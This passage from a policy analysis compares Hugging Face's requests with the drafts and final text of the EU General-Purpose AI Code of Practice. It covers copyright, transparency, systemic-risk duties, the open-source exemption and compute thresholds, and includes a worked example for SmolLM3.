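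Most of these restrictions were already in the second draft. But only developers of systemic-risk models would record evaluation results in the new form. Publication remained optional.

Hugging Face had argued that some of the documentation was redundant for open-source developers, and it was satisfied that the third draft exempted them from the documentation form. Those whose models carried systemic risk still had to use the form, but they could state that they had no acceptable use policy, and they could leave out intended and prohibited uses if their licence made such a description impossible. In its copyright section, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) required other developers to prohibit uses that infringe copyright, but exempted open-source models.

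### Simpler copyright rules, vaguer relief for SMEs

Hugging Face thought the copyright measures were moving in a promising direction. An EU website would list known piracy sites for crawlers to avoid, and the EU would host talks to settle which opt-out signals developers should recognise besides robots.txt. Small developers can follow a public list or an agreed standard without paying for much legal advice.

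The third draft also eased the rules on other people's datasets. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explained that developers would now only need to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt. Checking the supplier's website could be enough. This largely addresses Hugging Face's earlier concern about rules that don't fit open datasets.

Hugging Face still objected to the requirement for a copyright policy, which is hard to write for a model that anyone may use for any purpose in many countries. It also complained that the experts had replaced specific exemptions for SMEs with a general statement that compliance should be proportionate to a company's size. EANA, which represents European news agencies and often has opposite interests to Hugging Face on copyright, also found this statement "completely unclear".

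SMEs lost little in practice. The second draft had, among other things, exempted them from documenting their checks on datasets, which the third draft no longer required of anyone. But SMEs would again have to assign responsibility for the copyright policy, and without a list of exemptions they could not be sure which other duties the AI Office would relax for them.

Rightsholders had more to lose from the simpler rules. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, complained that AI developers could now rely on self-serving statements from dataset suppliers without independent verification. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) called the new version a mixed bag and criticised its lack of transparency on copyright, since developers would not have to publish even a summary of their copyright policies. CEPIC's criticism is fair, because a developer could meet the dataset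 rule by reading a supplier's website without looking at the data. Stricter checks would protect rightsholders better but would bring back the work that small developers had struggled with in the earlier drafts.

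## The final Code of July 2025 and the guide for open-source developers

The final Code was close to what Hugging Face wanted on opt-outs and open datasets. But it included little of the public transparency the company had asked for, and it kept all four compulsory risks. The table compares Hugging Face's main requests with the final text, though a match doesn't show that the company caused the outcome.

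| What Hugging Face wanted | What the final Code provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only cyber offence as a compulsory risk, at least until the next review | All four risks stay compulsory | Refused |
| Attention to accidents in critical settings and to privacy | Companies must draw on both when they look for further risks | Partly met |
| Independent researchers leading the study of risks | Companies lead, but usually have to bring in outside evaluators | Partly met |
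| More public documentation | Companies need only consider publishing it | Refused |
| Training data composition, data filtering, test results and energy use for downstream providers | Broad categories of data sources and a general account of data processing | Partly met |
| Encouragement to share evaluation results and data | A recital mentions the advantages of sharing methods and infrastructure, but not results | Refused |
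| Common guidance instead of a separate copyright policy for each developer | Each developer still needs a policy, but the Code gives an outline | Partly met |
| Copyright rules that suit open datasets | No duty to check datasets that other people compiled | Met |
| Common opt-out standards | Robots.txt, plus standards from standards bodies or EU-level talks | Met |
| Clear exemptions for SMEs | Specific relief on safety, only a general statement on copyright | Partly met |

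Hugging Face had also welcomed the plan for regular reviews. The European Commission has since said that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The four compulsory risks could therefore come up again in 2027.

### Compulsory risks and outside evaluators

Hugging Face had complained that harmful manipulation and loss of control were poorly defined. The experts reworded both definitions in the safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Harmful manipulation now means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company can now see more clearly what to look for, but the definitions don't cover how to test for it.

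Companies must therefore still show diligence without agreed methods. A company must still define measurable levels for each compulsory risk, but for other risks it may use different criteria if levels don't work. Its evaluations must be reproducible and predict how the model behaves outside the test. The experts suggest that evaluators have a PhD, a well-regarded test they developed or three years' experience, and that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. They also define "best practice" as what the providers of systemic-risk models accept as best. A small newcomer would thus be judged against methods its largest competitors had accepted, which is close to what Hugging Face feared.

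Companies also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four. They must draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, critical infrastructure, privacy, discrimination and concentration of power. The experts list unreliable performance and the use of a model for tasks it isn't suited to as possible causes. Hugging Face had warned about almost exactly this danger in December 2024. However, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, a global outage caused by a mediocre but widely used coding model might not qualify.

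Hugging Face got more of what it wanted on independent research. Systemic-risk models now normally need an outside assessment before release. A company can do without one if its model is as safe as a model that has already passed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The final Code also keeps the second draft's provisions on access for researchers after release. Companies must give evaluators access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. The company still chooses the evaluators, so the Code doesn't let researchers set the agenda.

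Some provisions particularly help open developers. Companies only have to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish them, and not at all if a more capable model is already available for download. The Code also keeps the third draft's relief for derived models, for teams that have the original's weights and all the other information a full assessment would require.

### What customers and the public can see

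*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) requires companies to publish only contact details for requesting documentation. Publishing the documentation itself is optional.

Downstream providers receive part of the documentation without asking. In the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, a developer ticks boxes to show where its training data came from, such as web crawling, user data or public datasets, and describes in general terms how it cleaned the data. Hugging Face was concerned about whether training data included test questions, which a tick next to "web crawling" doesn't show.

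The rest of the form is mostly for authorities, including the entries on energy use, computing power, bias, and checks for illegal content and personal data.

According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), downstream providers can also request any further information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the AI Act. The developer normally has to answer within 14 days, though it can protect trade secrets. A company that wants to use a model in a hospital could probably obtain some test results this way, but researchers and journalists have no right to make such requests.

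The final Code keeps the third draft's limit on publication for systemic-risk models. Companies have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risk. The summaries of model reports must include the main results of the risk assessment, but companies can remove sensitive commercial information. These rules do little to help small developers who want to learn from other companies' tests.

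### Copyright

The final copyright chapter is short. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces its five measures:

- Write a copyright policy in a single document and make somebody responsible for it.
- Don't get around paywalls when crawling the web, and leave out websites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers.
- Respect opt-outs.
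- Take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses.
- Give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain.

The five measures provide some of the common guidance that Hugging Face had asked for, but no template. Open-source developers can warn users against infringement in the documentation instead of changing their licences to prohibit it. The technical safeguards may be harder for them, because a filter on a company's own servers doesn't affect copies of the model that people have downloaded.

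The final Code drops the third draft's rule on checking other people's datasets and states only that copyright law still applies to such data. The change saves small developers some work but leaves them to judge the legal risk on their own. Rightsholders lost a check that CEPIC, the association of picture agencies, had considered too weak.

Developers must obey robots.txt and some other machine-readable opt-out signals. Another signal qualifies if a European or international standards body has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and agreed in talks at EU level. Small developers will benefit if these talks produce a clear list. Until then, they must decide for themselves which signals qualify.

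The chapter also contains one of the Code's few real requirements for public transparency. Developers have to publish information about their crawlers and how these handle opt-outs, and let rightsholders sign up for automatic updates.

### Small companies and the number of developers covered

The copyright chapter is as vague about small companies as the third draft was, and names no duty that SMEs can skip.

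The safety chapter makes more specific concessions to SMEs and slightly larger companies, called small mid-caps. They can submit less detailed reports, put one board member in charge of overseeing risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. These are useful, but they reach far fewer developers than clearer copyright rules would have.

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter shared some of Hugging Face's concern about how many companies it would cover. In a statement published with the Code, they repeated that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power and give companies a quick way to contest the classification.

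A higher compute threshold would spare companies whose models are large but no longer among the most advanced. It would offer less help to the small, highly capable teams Hugging Face had in mind, because the Commission could still classify their models.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission's guidelines on GPAI providers followed on 18 July 2025. Hugging Face had responded to the consultation on the guidelines in May. Kaffee uploaded that response under her username, frimelle, in *Upload EU policy files*, but the upload doesn't show that she wrote it.

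The Commission's working paper for the consultation suggested that a model could count as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. The final threshold is ten times higher, which matters for small developers. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with one billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the proposed threshold but far below the final one.

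### The guide for open-source developers

Hugging Face's list of policy materials has no entry on the final Code. The closest thing to a published response is its guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), published on 4 August, two days after the duties began to apply. Cailean Osborne wrote it with Kaffee and four others from Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation. According to MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025), the guide includes a checklist and an interactive tool for developers to work out their status.

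The guide explains how to comply and gives no overall verdict on the Code. It states that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily of their employers. It is positive about the AI Act's treatment of open source, which it describes as designed to make compliance easier. It doesn't return to the dispute over compulsory risks. It gives harmful content, security vulnerabilities and effects on society as examples of what a systemic-risk assessment might cover.

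A developer is a provider only if they place a model on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anybody pays for it. Nobody has settled exactly what this means for AI models, so Osborne and colleagues look to other EU rules for clues. The Commission's general guide to product law says that occasional supplies by hobbyists or charities usually don't count, though a non-profit can still be acting commercially. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, free software isn't treated as commercial if its maker earns nothing from it. So uploading a model to Hugging Face probably doesn't by itself make a hobbyist a provider. The AI Act doesn't apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research.

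**Who gets the open-source exemption.** A provider has to meet three conditions:

1. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two common software licences, probably qualify. Licences that allow only research or non-commercial use don't. The Commission accepts narrow restrictions that address serious risks to safety, security or fundamental rights.
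2. The provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.
3. The provider must not make money from the model. It may not charge for access, require users to buy support, show them advertising on its own platform as a condition of access, or collect their personal data in return. Offering the model in an open repository doesn't count as making money in itself.

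Many models that people call "open" fail the first condition. The guide gives Meta's Llama 3-8B as an example of a model that isn't exempt, and OLMo 2, from the research institute Ai2, as one that is. Companies that give a model away to attract customers for something else could find the condition on money hard to meet. A company that sells optional support probably meets it, but one that requires users to buy support to get access to the model does not.

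Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* calls for a list of the main data collections and a plain prose description of other sources. According to the guide, providers must fully disclose public datasets, describe private ones in general terms and give only limited detail about licensed data. A developer who relies on public datasets therefore still reveals more than one who buys or licenses data, an imbalance that Hugging Face had wanted to remove.

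Somebody who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If the original figure is unknown, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary GPAI model and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one with systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that few modifications should reach the limit for now, although the Commission expects more to do so in future.

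### An example: SmolLM3

Hugging Face's own language model SmolLM3 shows how these rules work together. The company released it in July 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It has about 3 billion parameters, and Hugging Face trained it on about 11 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute is:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

SmolLM3's training compute is twice the threshold for a GPAI model and one-fiftieth of the threshold for systemic risk. The model can also generate text for many purposes, so it very likely counts as general-purpose. Since anyone can download it for free under a permissive licence, it should qualify for the open-source exemption.

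Hugging Face therefore needs a copyright policy and a training data summary for SmolLM3. It doesn't have to fill in the documentation form or assess systemic risks. The company has until August 2027 to comply because the model was on the market before 2 August 2025. But the guide already linked to a training data summary for SmolLM3 as an example for other developers.

A developer who fine-tunes SmolLM3 would become a provider only after using more than about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train it on roughly 3.7 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, a large amount for a small team, takes less than a three-thousandth of that compute.

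The example also shows a benefit of openness. Because Hugging Face has disclosed the model's size and training data volume, anyone can calculate the limit. If these figures were secret, the fallback limit, only half as high, would apply.

### Who signed, and who checks

On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. It did not list Hugging Face. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission warns that new ones may not appear on the list immediately.

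Signing the Code would have limited practical value for a model like SmolLM3. The open-source exemption frees it from the transparency chapter, and it is too small for the safety chapter to apply. That leaves the copyright chapter, which Hugging Face can follow without signing. But signatories also belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. Membership might be useful to a company that cares about how the rules affect small developers. Mistral AI and Pleias, which also publish open models, did sign.

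In August 2025, the guide reported no known open-source model with systemic risk. If the chairs are right about how quickly models will pass 10^25 FLOP, open-source models will probably enter that category. The guide suggests that developers of very large models built mainly for research contest the systemic-risk classification by showing that the models' capabilities are not advanced enough.

Even now that the Commission can impose fines, open-source developers are difficult to supervise because they decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions for the exemption. Anyone can read the licence and download the weights, but outsiders can't tell from the weights how much data was used in training, so they can't calculate the compute. Exempt developers don't have to record the compute in the documentation form either. They must still have a copyright policy, which is one of their two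 remaining duties, but no developer has to publish one. A public summary of the policy would make the exemption easier to check and take small developers little work, but the Code only encourages them to publish it.
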